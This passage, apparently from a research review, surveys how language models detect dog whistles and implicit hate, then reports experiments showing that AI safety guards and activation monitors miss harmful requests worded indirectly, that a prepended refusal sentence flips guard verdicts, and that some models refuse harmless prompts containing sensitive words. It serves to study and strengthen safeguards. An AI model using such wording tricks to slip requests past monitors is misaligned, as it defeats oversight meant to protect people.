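The linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready explain dog whistles through the speaker's persona, the kind of person the speaker appears to be. McCready (2020) distinguishes two types in *Dogwhistles. Ideology and trust*. An "identifying" dog whistle only signals the persona, covertly. An "enriching" one also changes the message, but only for listeners who recognise the persona. Mendelsohn and colleagues illustrate the second type with a call to end "the cosmopolitan experiment". Most people hear a complaint about worldly elites, while a listener who recognises an antisemitic speaker takes "cosmopolitan" to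 mean Jewish.

According to Blackwell's description of Henderson and McCready's book *Signaling without Saying*, dog whistles should not be modelled on slurs or standard Gricean implicatures. A slur's insult is part of its ordinary meaning, so the speaker lacks a dog whistler's plausible deniability.

Bayes' rule gives a simple version of the listener's inference:

P(group | phrase) = P(phrase | group) × P(group) / P(phrase)

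Suppose members of an extremist group use a phrase ten times as often as other people. If 1% of the writers on a website belong to the group, somebody who uses the phrase has about a 9% chance of being a member. On a forum where half the writers belong, the chance is about 91%. A program that reads only the words has to give the same answer in both places.

These accounts imply that a detector needs different information for different dog whistles. For an overt dog whistle, it needs the coded meaning, as it would for a code word, and some indication of which community the speaker is addressing. If Henderson and McCready are right, it also needs evidence about the speaker. A covert dog whistle has no coded meaning to learn, because its effect depends on the audience's associations. A classifier could learn that the phrase "inner-city crime" tends to activate racial attitudes, but someone who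 asks an AI model for a speech on the subject might be a strategist who wants that effect or a councillor whose district includes the inner city.

### Three tasks with one name

Researchers who write about "detecting" dog whistles may mean any of three tasks, and a program can be good at one and very bad at another.

| Task | What the program receives | What it has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | A term from a list of dog whistles | The hidden meaning |
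| Disambiguation | A listed term, its hidden meaning and some sentences that contain it | The sentences that use the hidden meaning |
| Discovery | A large collection of posts and a few known dog whistles | Dog whistles that are not on the list |

Mendelsohn and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3 could explain dog whistles. They compiled a glossary of 340 dog whistles, mostly American, from academic work, news reports and online wikis, then asked GPT-3 what 480 terms and variants from it meant. They worded each question in twelve ways, some of which included a definition of "dog whistle" or a hint that the term "secretly" meant something. One of the researchers read all 5,760 answers and recorded how often GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning.

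| | Without "secretly" | With "secretly" |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of a dog whistle | 8.5% | 29.6% |
| With a definition | 43.7% | 54.3% |

GPT-3 explained 80.3% of the dog whistles correctly at least once, so its training had evidently covered most of them, but it rarely gave the hidden meaning when asked a plain question. Every one of these prompts also told GPT-3 which word was suspicious. Developers can put a definition in a classifier's instructions, but they can't tell it in advance which word in a request to suspect.

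The test also included no ordinary words for comparison. If a model gave a sinister meaning to anything described as secret, its score would not have dropped, so the higher scores don't show that GPT-3 could distinguish a dog whistle from an innocent phrase.

GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning in 56.0% of answers about terms from formal or offline speech but only 29.4% of answers about internet terms. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised articles that expose particular phrases as dog whistles, in which case it would be best at explaining the ones outsiders already know about.

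### Telling coded use from ordinary use

Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, first tested four language models on 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle. They asked each model whether a dog whistle was present, which words it was and what it meant. They also asked 62 paid online workers, who chose their answers from a list of options.

| Accuracy | Online workers | GPT-4, without examples | Gemini, with examples |
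|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a dog whistle is present | 66.8% | 85.0% | 86.7% |
| Which words it is | 49.0% | 59.8% | 75.5% |
| What it means | 47.3% | 54.6% | 73.5% |

Both models beat the workers, but GPT-4's accuracy fell by 25 points when it had to point to the dog whistle. Kruk and colleagues found that models often gave the right verdict but picked out a provocative phrase that wasn't coded. A moderation system that records only the verdict would count these answers as successes, even though the model had reacted to nearby wording instead of the dog whistle.

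The researchers then tested disambiguation, which is easier because the model receives the term and its hidden meaning. They showed each model about ten sentences containing the term and asked which ones used it as a dog whistle. To improve precision, they asked the same question several times and kept only the answers that never changed. This raised GPT-4's precision on coded uses to 96.2% but lowered its recall. Gemini and Mixtral were less useful, partly because they tended to avoid discussing harmful content. Gemini's interface blocked some answers about sentences with words such as "terrorists", even with its adjustable filters set to block nothing.

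Kruk and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort more than 100,000 passages from Reddit and the US Congress that contained a term from the glossary of Mendelsohn and colleagues. They collected 16,550 coded examples, about one in six of the passages. The real share is probably somewhat higher, since the method discards doubtful cases, but a filter that flagged every glossary term would apparently have been wrong most of the time.

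When the researchers checked 400 of the examples by hand, 85.3% were correct, compared with 95.7% on the small test set they had prepared. Some of the errors were dog whistles with an unexpected meaning. The glossary lists "terrorist" as an Islamophobic term, for instance, but some Reddit users applied it to liberals. Counting such cases as correct raises the figure to 89.4%.

Most of the remaining errors involved speakers who referred to a hidden meaning without endorsing it. One was a member of Congress who warned in 2001 of fears in the Muslim world that America's campaign against terrorism would become a war against Islam. She was objecting to the association between Muslims and terrorism, but GPT-4 labelled her remark a dog whistle.

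This kind of mistake probably becomes more common as a dog whistle becomes better known. Mendelsohn and colleagues tracked who mentioned Willie Horton in Congress. In 1988 the speakers were extremely conservative, but soon after critics exposed the advertisement about him as racist, the average speaker became more liberal. *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* describes an idealised "life cycle" for such expressions. A program that still treats the name as a dog whistle near the end of that cycle will mostly catch people who are complaining about it.

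### Finding terms nobody has listed

Discovering new dog whistles is much harder. In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) gave programs a fifth of the known dog whistles in a collection of posts and measured how many of the rest the programs found. They used 16,000 Reddit posts that all contained a dog whistle, about 300,000 posts from Gab (a social network popular with the far right) and 7 million tweets.

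The paper's own system, EarShot, turns each post into a vector that represents its meaning. For every post with a known dog whistle, it finds the most similar other post, in the hope that the two writers share a point of view. One version then has a language model list the dog whistles in these posts. Another version, which needs less computing power, uses a classifier to discard the posts that don't seem hateful and extracts keywords from the rest.

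Sasse and colleagues scored the programs with a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision, because a human has to check every suggestion:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

The best results on each collection were:

| Collection | Version of EarShot | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Language model lists terms | 20.3% | 56.3% | 23.3% |
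| Gab | Classifier and keywords | 14.8% | 1.7% | 5.7% |
| Twitter | Classifier and keywords | 10.0% | 1.5% | 4.6% |

On Twitter, EarShot found about two of the roughly 140 terms it was meant to find, a recall of 1.5%. The version that relies on a language model found 60% of them, but more than 99% of its suggestions were wrong. The masked-word method of Zhu and colleagues, which got half of its top ten drug terms right, never scored above 1.2% here. Sasse and colleagues attribute this to the method's restriction to single words or pieces of words, since many dog whistles are phrases. It probably also does poorly because dog whistles fit their surroundings so well.

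The programs missed every emoji, along with phrases such as "Federal Reserve" that people mostly use innocently. They also tended to miss recent terms, which are the main reason to want a discovery program. One such term is "jogger", which became a racist code word in 2020 after Ahmaud Arbery, a black man, was killed while out running.

These scores may understate the models' ability. As in the tests on drug slang, a genuine term missing from the reference list counted as a mistake. The tests also used small language models, with at most 13 billion parameters, and a larger one would probably do better. But even the collection of tweets described as realistic made the task easier than it would be on an ordinary social network, because one tweet in seven contained a listed term and the usual share would be far lower.

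### The private vocabulary of extremist forums

Extremist groups also invent words for everyday use among themselves. For *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) collected 19.4 million posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront and from Incels, a misogynistic forum for men who consider themselves unable to find a partner. Sociologists who specialise in these groups reviewed 3,050 candidate words from each site and identified 1,401 as in-group language on Incels and 399 on Stormfront.

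The researchers then tested how well seven language models could reproduce these judgments. The best was Llama 3.3, with an F1 score of 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront. Much of the difference came from spelling. Incels users build hundreds of words from a few parts, such as "-cel" for a type of incel, and a model can recognise these words from their spelling alone. When the researchers left out words with the most common parts, the best score for Incels fell to 71.0%.

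Examples of use helped Llama 3.3 define terms much more accurately. Given only a word and an explanation of what in-group language is, it correctly defined 44.7% of the Incels terms. With fuller instructions and ten posts containing the word, it defined 90.3%. With ten posts, it defined 73.5% of the Stormfront terms, perhaps because that forum relies more on acronyms and symbols. "KLASP", for example, stands for a Ku Klux Klan motto, which ordinary context doesn't reveal. Examples can also mislead the model. "Apache" is a transphobic joke on these forums, but every example the model received for it was about real helicopters.

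Some mistakes would matter for safety. In one Incels post, "roping" meant committing suicide and "going ER" meant carrying out a mass murder of women. Llama 3.3 interpreted the first as forming romantic relationships and the second as feeling extreme distress or rage. De Kock and colleagues point out that developers commonly remove toxic text from training data so that models won't imitate it, which may also leave them less able to understand such text. When the researchers gave a smaller model extra training on the forum posts, its macro F1 score rose by up to 5.2 points on the task of judging how radical a text was.

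A classifier can recognise the vocabulary and still misjudge whether a message is harmful. Another of their examples is advice to exercise for better looks and health, written almost entirely in incel slang. A classifier that flagged it would be right about the writer's community but would mistake harmless advice for a danger.

### Hate without slurs

A writer can express hatred without coded words, through a stereotype, a sarcastic question or a complaint about being replaced. Researchers call this implicit hate. Early datasets contained too little of it because hateful posts are rare, and researchers often chose which posts to label by searching for offensive keywords. Wiegand and colleagues drew attention to the resulting bias in 2019.

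Suppose a site has 100 hateful posts and 30 contain a slur. A researcher who searches for slurs will collect those 30 and miss the other 70. If the test set comes from the same search, a classifier can score almost perfectly without being tested on hateful posts that contain no slur, which are the most common kind on the site.

Latent Hatred, a dataset published in 2021, avoids this by choosing tweets according to who posted them. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (Brook and Markov, 2025) describes it as 21,480 tweets from the accounts of known hate groups. About 62% are not hateful, 33% are implicitly hateful and only 5% are explicitly hateful. The implicit tweets are labelled by type: incitement, claims of inferiority, irony, stereotypes, threats or white grievance. However, even the harmless tweets come from hate groups, so they may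 not resemble what other people write.

Brook and Markov tested whether background knowledge helps a classifier with these tweets. They asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write a neutral summary of the people, events and implied meanings in each tweet, without telling it that the task concerned hate speech. They turned the tweet and the summary into separate vectors and trained a small neural network on the pair. They measured the result by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the hateful and harmless classes, giving both equal weight regardless of size.

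The network scored 0.72 with the tweets alone and 0.75 with the summaries. Extracts from Wikipedia lowered the score to 0.70. Gemini also scored 0.70 when it classified the tweets directly. If missing knowledge were the main obstacle, the summaries should have raised the score by more than three points. Gemini may have left important facts out of the summaries, or some of the labels may depend on judgments that a summary can't settle.

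Results from Nge, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation*, look worse still. They trained several models on each of three collections of posts and tested them on held-out posts from the same collection. The table gives the results for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that performed best overall. The fourth column gives the accuracy of labelling every post harmless, calculated from the size of each class.

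| Collection | Share hateful | Accuracy | Accuracy of "always harmless" | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit hate in tweets by extremist groups | 24% | 75.7% | 76.0% | 0.48 |
| Explicit hate on Stormfront | 11% | 93.2% | 89.1% | 0.82 |
| Hate on Gab and Reddit | 36% | 91.9% | 64.0% | 0.91 |

On implicit hate, the model did no better than a program that never flags anything, assuming tweets without the implicit label count as harmless. Rebalancing the training data raised its macro F1 to 0.57 but lowered its accuracy to 69.5%. The comparison across the three collections is rough because they differ in more than explicitness. Brook and Markov got much better results on similar tweets with a simpler classifier, which suggests the training set-up explains part of the failure.

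A classifier trained on explicit abuse has also never had to learn to recognise any other kind. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) cites the SoftHateBench benchmark, whose results indicate that many systems that detect explicit hate fail when a writer presents the same hostility as a reasoned argument.

Mendelsohn and colleagues had already done a more controlled test with Perspective, Google's toxicity filter. They took 237 hateful sentences with a blank where a group's name belonged, and filled the blank with the group's ordinary name, a slur or a dog whistle, which produced 7,665 sentences. The dog whistle versions had the lowest average toxicity score, although the rest of the sentence was the same hateful text. Slurs also scored lower on average than ordinary names such as "Jewish". Perspective's scores seem to have depended partly on whether it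 detected that a sentence was about a minority group, and some of the slurs may have been too rare for it to detect this.

This weakness can carry over to systems that include such classifiers. On Gab, the version of EarShot that filters posts with a hate-speech classifier found mainly explicit slurs, while a much simpler program that compares word vectors found subtler terms. Classifiers that screen requests to AI models have a similar problem when their training examples are mostly blunt.

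Newer general-purpose models can match specialised classifiers without training on hate speech. Becker and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label 7,838 AI-written texts that people had already judged, and it agreed with them on 86.4%. Its F1 score for hate was 0.865, almost identical to the 0.864 of the best specialised detector in the original study. Most disagreements were false alarms. The model's F1 score ranged from 0.75 for texts about Asian people to 0.96 for texts about Christians. The researchers did not report results for implicit hate separately, so the overall figure may overstate how well the model recognises it.

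Explicit definitions still help, as they did with GPT-3. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to classify reports of antisemitic incidents. The model failed to recognise one incident as antisemitic until the researchers added definitions of specific kinds of harm. Definitions helped most with rhetoric, such as old conspiracy theories, while worked examples helped most with acts such as assault.

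None of these studies tested the strongest current models, which have probably learned more of the vocabulary. The closest evidence is the test on coded social media posts described earlier, in which GPT-5.4 still missed many private meanings.

### When annotators disagree

All these scores measure agreement with human labels, and people often disagree about what is hateful. Brook and Markov describe a study in which Menini and colleagues had annotators relabel a set of posts with the surrounding conversation included. The share they called abusive fell from 18% to 10%. A classifier trained on the first labels would learn to flag many posts that people consider acceptable once they see what the writer was replying to.

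Researchers check for disagreement with a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In pilot rounds for the forum vocabulary, de Kock and colleagues measured agreement between one of the researchers and the expert annotators, with kappas of 0.76 and 0.79. If chance agreement was 50%, a kappa of 0.76 means that two people who knew the subject disagreed on about one word in eight. A single expert then labelled the full list for each forum, so a model's answer that differs from the list may sometimes be defensible.

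Another way to handle disagreement is to drop the disputed examples. Kruk and colleagues did this for their test sets and lost fewer than five examples, but the policy leaves only cases that two people with experience in the field found clear. Real moderators also have to decide the unclear ones. Halevy and colleagues prefer to replace broad labels such as "hateful" with more concrete ones, such as vandalism or the use of a historical trope, because annotators agree more easily on what happened than on whether it was harmful.

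Better instructions may not make a dog whistle's hidden meaning easier to confirm. The people most qualified to confirm it are those who use it, and Mendelsohn and colleagues note that they have little incentive to help. Outsiders can also mistake a targeted group's own speech for an attack on that group. For example, Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary includes "goy", a Yiddish word for a non-Jew that antisemites have adopted, and "baby mama", which comes from African American English.

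Scholars disagree on whether a dog whistle requires intent. Saul counts unwitting repetition as a dog whistle, while other writers cited by Kruk and colleagues treat intent as essential. Two annotators could therefore agree on what a journalist did in replaying the Willie Horton advertisement and still give the broadcast opposite labels.

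## How far do AI safety classifiers depend on explicit wording?

Perspective's trouble with dog whistles suggests that a classifier can depend heavily on explicit wording. Karne measured this dependence in classifiers that screen requests to AI models by keeping each harmful request the same and changing only how openly it stated its aim. One widely used guard model flagged 94% of the requests when they were worded bluntly and 15% when they were worded indirectly. The guard model that did best on indirect wording still missed about two in five of those requests.

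### One request in three wordings

The requests came from three public collections of harmful prompts, Aegis 2.0, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. Karne kept each original and had an AI model write two more versions, so that every request had an indirect form that implies its aim, a direct form that states it plainly, and a blunt form that softens nothing. Two AI judges checked that the request was the same in all three and rated each version's explicitness from 1 to 10. The ratings averaged 3.3 for the indirect versions, 6.2 for the direct and 9.1 for the blunt.

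Karne started with 714 requests and dropped 67. The AI model had refused to rewrite 29 of those 67, mostly on biological topics, so the remaining 647 leave out some of the most dangerous subjects.

Two people compared the blunt, direct and indirect versions of 100 sampled requests without knowing which was which. They judged that all three versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of cases, and picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. But they put all three in the intended order only 38% and 33% of the time, compared with 17% by chance, and often found the direct version more explicit than the blunt one. The contrast between indirect wording and the other two is therefore well supported, but small differences between direct and blunt wording mean little.

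Karne then sent every version eight times to Gemma 4, an open Google model. A version counted as answered if at least one of the eight replies gave the harmful help. Gemma 4 answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

Gemma 4 refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more softly. To check whether the softer versions were simply milder requests that the model was right to answer, Karne had the answers graded against the original requests. For 297 of the 344, two automatic graders both rated at least one answer harmful. Two annotators read 200 of the answers and found that nearly all gave usable help with the original request.

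### What the monitors caught

Karne tested four guard models: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, WildGuard, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about a written policy before giving a verdict. He also tested three monitors that read Gemma 4's activations. The linear probe reads them at the request's last token (a word or piece of a word), and the attention probe learns which tokens to weight most. Latent Guard checks whether a request's activations are closer to the average for 100 harmful prompts or for 100 harmless ones. Each monitor's threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary chatbot prompts.

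The last two columns of the table split the indirect requests into the 340 that Gemma 4 answered and the 307 that it refused.

| Monitor | Flagged, indirect | Flagged, direct | Flagged, blunt | Recall on answered indirect requests | Recall on refused indirect requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 4% | 26% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 26% | 55% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 47% | 63% |
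| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 55% | 63% |
| Linear probe | 43% | 79% | 94% | 21% | 67% |
| Attention probe | 45% | 94% | 99% | 22% | 71% |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 72% | 87% | 24% | 66% |

Karne separates answered requests from refused ones because a monitor adds little by flagging a request that the model would have refused anyway. Recall on answered requests counts only the cases where a miss lets harmful help through. On this measure, Llama Guard 3 caught about one request in 25, and the three monitors that read activations had lower recall than every guard except that one.

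Severity could explain some of the gap, because the answered and refused requests are different, and Gemma 4 might answer the milder ones while the monitors flag the worse ones. Karne sorted the requests into eight kinds of harm and found that the guards, taken together, had lower recall on answered requests in every kind, but severity can also vary within a kind. The 344 requests that Gemma 4 refused in blunt wording and answered in a softer one are better evidence, because they allow the same request to be compared across wordings. Llama Guard 3 failed to flag 321 of them in a wording that Gemma 4 answered, Qwen3Guard 245, WildGuard 177 and gpt-oss-safeguard 153.

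gpt-oss-safeguard's lead is less secure than it looks. Its scores are so close to the maximum that numerical noise determines some verdicts, and between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changed between runs. Karne used the majority verdict of three runs. The model's results also vary less with wording partly because it missed about a quarter of the blunt requests.

A company could catch more of these requests by accepting more false alarms. With thresholds that flag 10% of ordinary prompts, WildGuard let through only 39 of the 344 requests, though Llama Guard 3 still let through 272. Few companies would want to interrupt that many ordinary requests. The figures also depend on which harmless prompts are used to set the threshold. When Karne used a different collection of real conversations, Qwen3Guard let through 330 requests instead of 245, but every monitor still caught refused requests more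 often than answered ones.

Adding a second monitor helped little. Karne held each pair to a combined false-positive rate of 1% and flagged a request if either monitor did. Under this rule, no pair did better than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Averaging the two monitors' scores helped only one of the 21 pairs, WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard, which let through 133 requests. All seven monitors together let through 184. The monitors tended to miss the same requests, which limited how much a second one could add.

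*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) found a similar overlap in three other models. Each model answered between 366 and 568 persuasively framed harmful requests that both Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3 had let through.

### How a good score can hide the misses

Researchers often sum up a classifier in a single number called AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half:

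AUROC = P(score of harmful request > score of harmless request)

WildGuard flagged only 54% of indirect requests, although its AUROC on them was 0.96 (guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1). The attention probe flagged 45% and had an AUROC of 0.92.

The two figures are compatible because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It equals the average share of harmless prompts that each harmful request outscores. A request that outscores 95% of harmless prompts counts as 0.95 in that average. But if the threshold lets the classifier flag only 1% of harmless prompts, a request has to outscore about 99% of them to be caught, so this one gets through. If every harmful request outscored exactly 98% of harmless prompts, the AUROC would be 0.98, but the classifier would catch none of them at that threshold.

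AUROC also pools requests the model would refuse with those it would answer, so high scores on the first group can make up for low scores on the second.

The choice of test requests makes the usual figures look even better. Karne's AI model classed 335 of the 647 original requests as blunt, 298 as direct and only 14 as indirect. Qwen3Guard's AUROC was 0.99 on direct wording and 1.00 on blunt wording, so a developer who tested it on the original collections would have seen hardly any sign of the problem. Golchin and Wetter (2026) likewise conclude in *Intent Laundering* that two widely used safety datasets rely too heavily on words and phrases with openly negative connotations.

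### What changes inside the model and the guard

Karne next looked for the cause in the activations. He averaged the activations for a set of harmful prompts and subtracted the average for a set of harmless ones. The result is a direction in activation space, and a request's harm reading is its position along that direction. The unit is the standard deviation of the readings for ordinary prompts, so a reading of +3 is far above normal for harmless text.

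Gemma 4's harm reading fell as the wording softened. It dropped by an average of 3.8 standard deviations for the 344 requests that the model refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording. Indirect requests averaged +1.2 when the model answered them and +3.1 when it refused. Latent Guard measures essentially the same quantity, and its threshold was +2.1, between those two averages. Reading the activations helped so little because, when softer wording lowers the harm reading, the model tends to answer the request and a monitor that relies on that reading tends to miss it.

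The reading also dropped for these requests, by 2.1 standard deviations, when Karne took the same kind of reading inside Qwen3Guard, a guard model. Because a guard model is a separate network, its result could in principle have been different.

These readings are only correlations, so Karne also intervened in Qwen3Guard. Using half of the requests, he measured the average shift in the guard's activations from the indirect to the blunt version. He then took the indirect requests in the other half that Gemma 4 had answered and added part or all of this shift to their activations, without changing the text. The table shows the share of these requests that Qwen3Guard flagged.

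| Size of the push (1 = the average shift from indirect to blunt) | Explicitness direction | Same direction with its harm component removed | Explicitness direction from harmless requests | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

A random push of the same size did almost nothing, so the guard wasn't just reacting to disturbed activations. Karne measured the direction in the fourth column on harmless prompts in indirect, direct and blunt wording, so it should represent bluntness alone. Yet a full push along it made Qwen3Guard flag 96% of the requests.

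Karne treats this as consistent with his explanation, not proof of it. He tested one guard with one way of finding directions, and removing a single harm direction may leave other information about harm in place. He also applied the pushes only to harmful requests. If bluntness itself raises the score, the same push should make harmless requests look unsafe too, and testing this would strengthen the case.

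### Is the dependence always a mistake?

Some dependence on explicit wording is reasonable. A request could reach the top of the judges' scale by openly stating a malicious purpose, and a classifier that infers purpose should give a higher score when the sender states one. Scores may therefore fall partly because the softer wording leaves out real evidence of purpose.

This defence doesn't work for a classifier that is supposed to judge the requested act. The three versions ask for the same help, and Gemma 4's answers mostly provided it, so a guard that flags the blunt version for the act it requests should flag the indirect one too.

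Guards can miss harmful intent that people recognise. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested robot instructions that kept the physical task the same but added a sentence giving a reason for it. When the reason was openly harmful, the guards flagged between 92% and 98% of the instructions. At the two softer levels of wording, they flagged at most 2%, except for Llama Guard 3, which flagged 6% and 33%. Human annotators recognised the harmful intent in 82% of the softest instructions. One of the robot systems carried out the task in at least 95% of runs whatever the stated reason, so only a guard was likely to stop it.

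Other apparent misses come from flaws in the test data. The error analysis in *GLiGuard* (2026) found implicit harm that the guard had missed, but also harmless requests that annotators had labeled harmful, such as "wipe out the competition" and a request for the personal data of Frodo Baggins, a fictional character. Some snippets were impossible to judge without the rest of the conversation. Errors like these lower a guard's measured recall, but they can't easily explain Karne's result, because a wrong label would apply equally to all three versions of a request.

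The guards also do more than match alarming words. XSTest is a set of 250 harmless prompts that contain a word such as "kill" in an innocent sense. At the same thresholds as before, WildGuard flagged none of them, Qwen3Guard 0.4%, Llama Guard 3 1.6% and gpt-oss-safeguard 4.0%. XSTest has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their guards on similar examples. But the result suggests that the directness of the whole request raises a guard's score more than any single word in it does.

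Individual phrases still have some effect. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes an experiment that revealed XSTest prompts to guards a tenth at a time, from left to right. Conventional guards' scores often jumped as soon as a short, suspicious-looking fragment appeared.

Models that have learned to refuse harmful requests themselves can be much cruder. *DeShortcut-Align* reports a test with 150 harmful prompts and 150 harmless ones that used the same sensitive vocabulary, for example in questions about defending a computer system. A conventionally trained reasoning model refused 98.7% of the harmful prompts and 94.7% of the harmless ones. It had learned to refuse prompts containing this vocabulary, largely regardless of whether the request was harmful.

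A larger guard doesn't necessarily do better. *AgentHazard* (2026) tested guards on harmful computer tasks that arrive as a series of harmless-looking steps. No guard flagged more than 5% of the first steps. With all the steps in view, the best guard flagged 27% of the tasks. The three sizes of Qwen3Guard all flagged between 15% and 17%, although the largest has more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. The paper concludes that the guards are probably limited by their training data. That would fit Karne's findings, since he reduced the gap considerably by retraining guards on all three wordings.

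### The refusal-cue shortcut

Karne's experiment can't show where the dependence on wording came from, partly because the developers of several guards have not published their training data. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examines a related shortcut that is easier to trace, in guards that judge whether a model's response is harmful. The results don't apply directly to guards that screen requests, but they show how a classifier can learn a pattern in the labels as a rule.

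The researchers found that WildGuardMix, the training data for WildGuard, contains 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, all labelled "unharmful". This is expected, since refusals usually contain nothing harmful. But it includes no response that apologises, declines and then gives the harmful help anyway, so a rule that treats refusal language as a sign of safety fits the training data perfectly.

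To test whether guards had learned this rule, Feng and colleagues took 282 harmful responses and tried adding each of three refusal sentences to the start, leaving the harmful content unchanged. WildGuard had correctly flagged 67.4% of the original responses. For 37.7% of the responses, at least one refusal sentence changed its verdict from harmful to harmless, so it lost more than half of its correct verdicts. Three control sentences, one of them a fact about the capital of France, changed the verdict for only 0.7% of the responses.

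| Guard | Training data | Verdicts changed by a refusal sentence | Verdicts changed by a control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner, smaller version | A similar dataset, with few harmful refusals | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner, larger version | Same as above | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard | Aegis 2.0, with more varied safe responses | 5.6% | 5.3% |
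| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning | A reasoning dataset derived from Aegis 2.0 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The guards trained on the lopsided data were the most vulnerable, and for the two trained on Aegis 2.0 data, a refusal worked hardly better than an irrelevant sentence. Aegis 2.0 had added 5,200 safe responses that explain a danger or suggest an alternative, as well as plain refusals. The guards also differ in their underlying models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training data, but the pattern is what we would expect from shortcut learning.

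The effect also grew as the refusal became more complete. A bare statement of inability changed 4.6% of WildGuard's verdicts, and the full sentence changed 21.4%. A fragment of the same sentence that expressed no refusal changed none. WildGuard seems to have learned to detect when a response expresses a refusal, and then to discount the rest of the response. The guard in Karne's experiment may similarly detect explicit wording correctly but give it too much weight.

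Feng and colleagues partly separated the shortcut from the useful ability. In seven guards, they identified components that contributed to the shortcut (between 0.7% and 8.6% of those examined) and switched them off. The average share of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while accuracy on unaltered responses hardly changed. Guards that also reported whether a response was a refusal still did so almost as well as before.

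### Does intent emerge deeper in the network?

A language model processes text through successive layers, and earlier research suggests that the first layers deal mostly with the form of the words and later ones with their meaning. If so, a monitor might avoid depending on wording by tracking how the model's processing of a request changes from layer to layer. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, built such a monitor, called HERALD.

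For every layer, HERALD has a harm direction that best separates harmful from harmless training prompts. It then measures how closely the activations at the last token of a new request align with that direction:

p(l) = cosine of the angle between the activations at layer l and the harm direction at layer l

This number tends to rise steadily through the layers for harmful prompts, while it stays flat or fluctuates for harmless ones. HERALD reduces the sequence to seven features, such as the final value, how steadily it rises and the layer where the rise begins. A very small classifier then uses these features to label the prompt harmful or harmless.

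HERALD did well on the eight benchmarks chosen. Its average F1 score was 89.3 out of 100 with its best underlying model, compared with 87.8 for the best of four guard models. The last layer's value alone scored 87.8, and the rest of the sequence added 1.5 points.

The benchmarks can show whether this helps with indirect requests only if they include such requests. HarmBench and a version of Aegis are among the eight, and Karne's ratings indicate that almost none of the requests he drew from them were indirect. XSTest mainly tests for false alarms. Mohammad and Bayazıt describe only two of the eight, ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, as having a high proportion of implicit or context-dependent harm. HERALD did worst on these two, scoring 74.6 on ToxicChat and 73.1 on OpenAI Moderation, compared with 78.9 and 81.5 for the best guard. The researchers suggest that implicit harm doesn't reliably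 produce the rising pattern, though they also think the style of these benchmarks may differ too much from the training data.

One of Mohammad and Bayazıt's measurements is hard to reconcile with the idea that hidden intent takes longer to emerge. In a 32-layer model, the harm signal first appeared at about layer 7 for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and at about layer 14 for direct harmful requests. If a concealed purpose needed more processing, the signal should appear later for jailbreaks. Mohammad and Bayazıt explain that jailbreaks reveal their purpose gradually, but that describes the order of the words in the prompt, and the activations at the last token can draw on all of those words even in the earliest layers. A simpler explanation is that jailbreaks have a distinctive style, which early layers can detect without identifying the request.

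Social stereotypes, the least explicit category, fit the theory better. Their signal appeared at about layer 19 but rose the least steadily, which makes them hard for HERALD to catch. In Karne's experiment, all seven monitors that read activations flagged fewer requests as the wording softened. These monitors used layers between 26 and 40 of Gemma 4, and none followed the whole sequence of layers as HERALD does, so running HERALD on Karne's three wordings would be the obvious next test.

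### Beyond one model and one language

Karne's main results concern the requests that Gemma 4 would answer. He repeated the guard tests with a more permissive model, Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests. The best guard had refused the blunt versions of 470 of these, but it let through 195 of those 470 when they were phrased indirectly. The analysis of a target model's activations covers only Gemma 4. Every request was a single message in English, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a purpose becomes clear over a conversation.

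*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison across languages, measures whether models themselves respond safely, rather than how well separate guards work. It covers 1.9 million responses to 315 prompts in ten languages, from 16 commercial models tested at various settings, for a total of 61 configurations.

A prompt can get an unsafe response because the model is weak on safety, because the prompt is hard to refuse in any language, or because something goes wrong in one language. Zhang and colleagues separate these with a model borrowed from educational testing:

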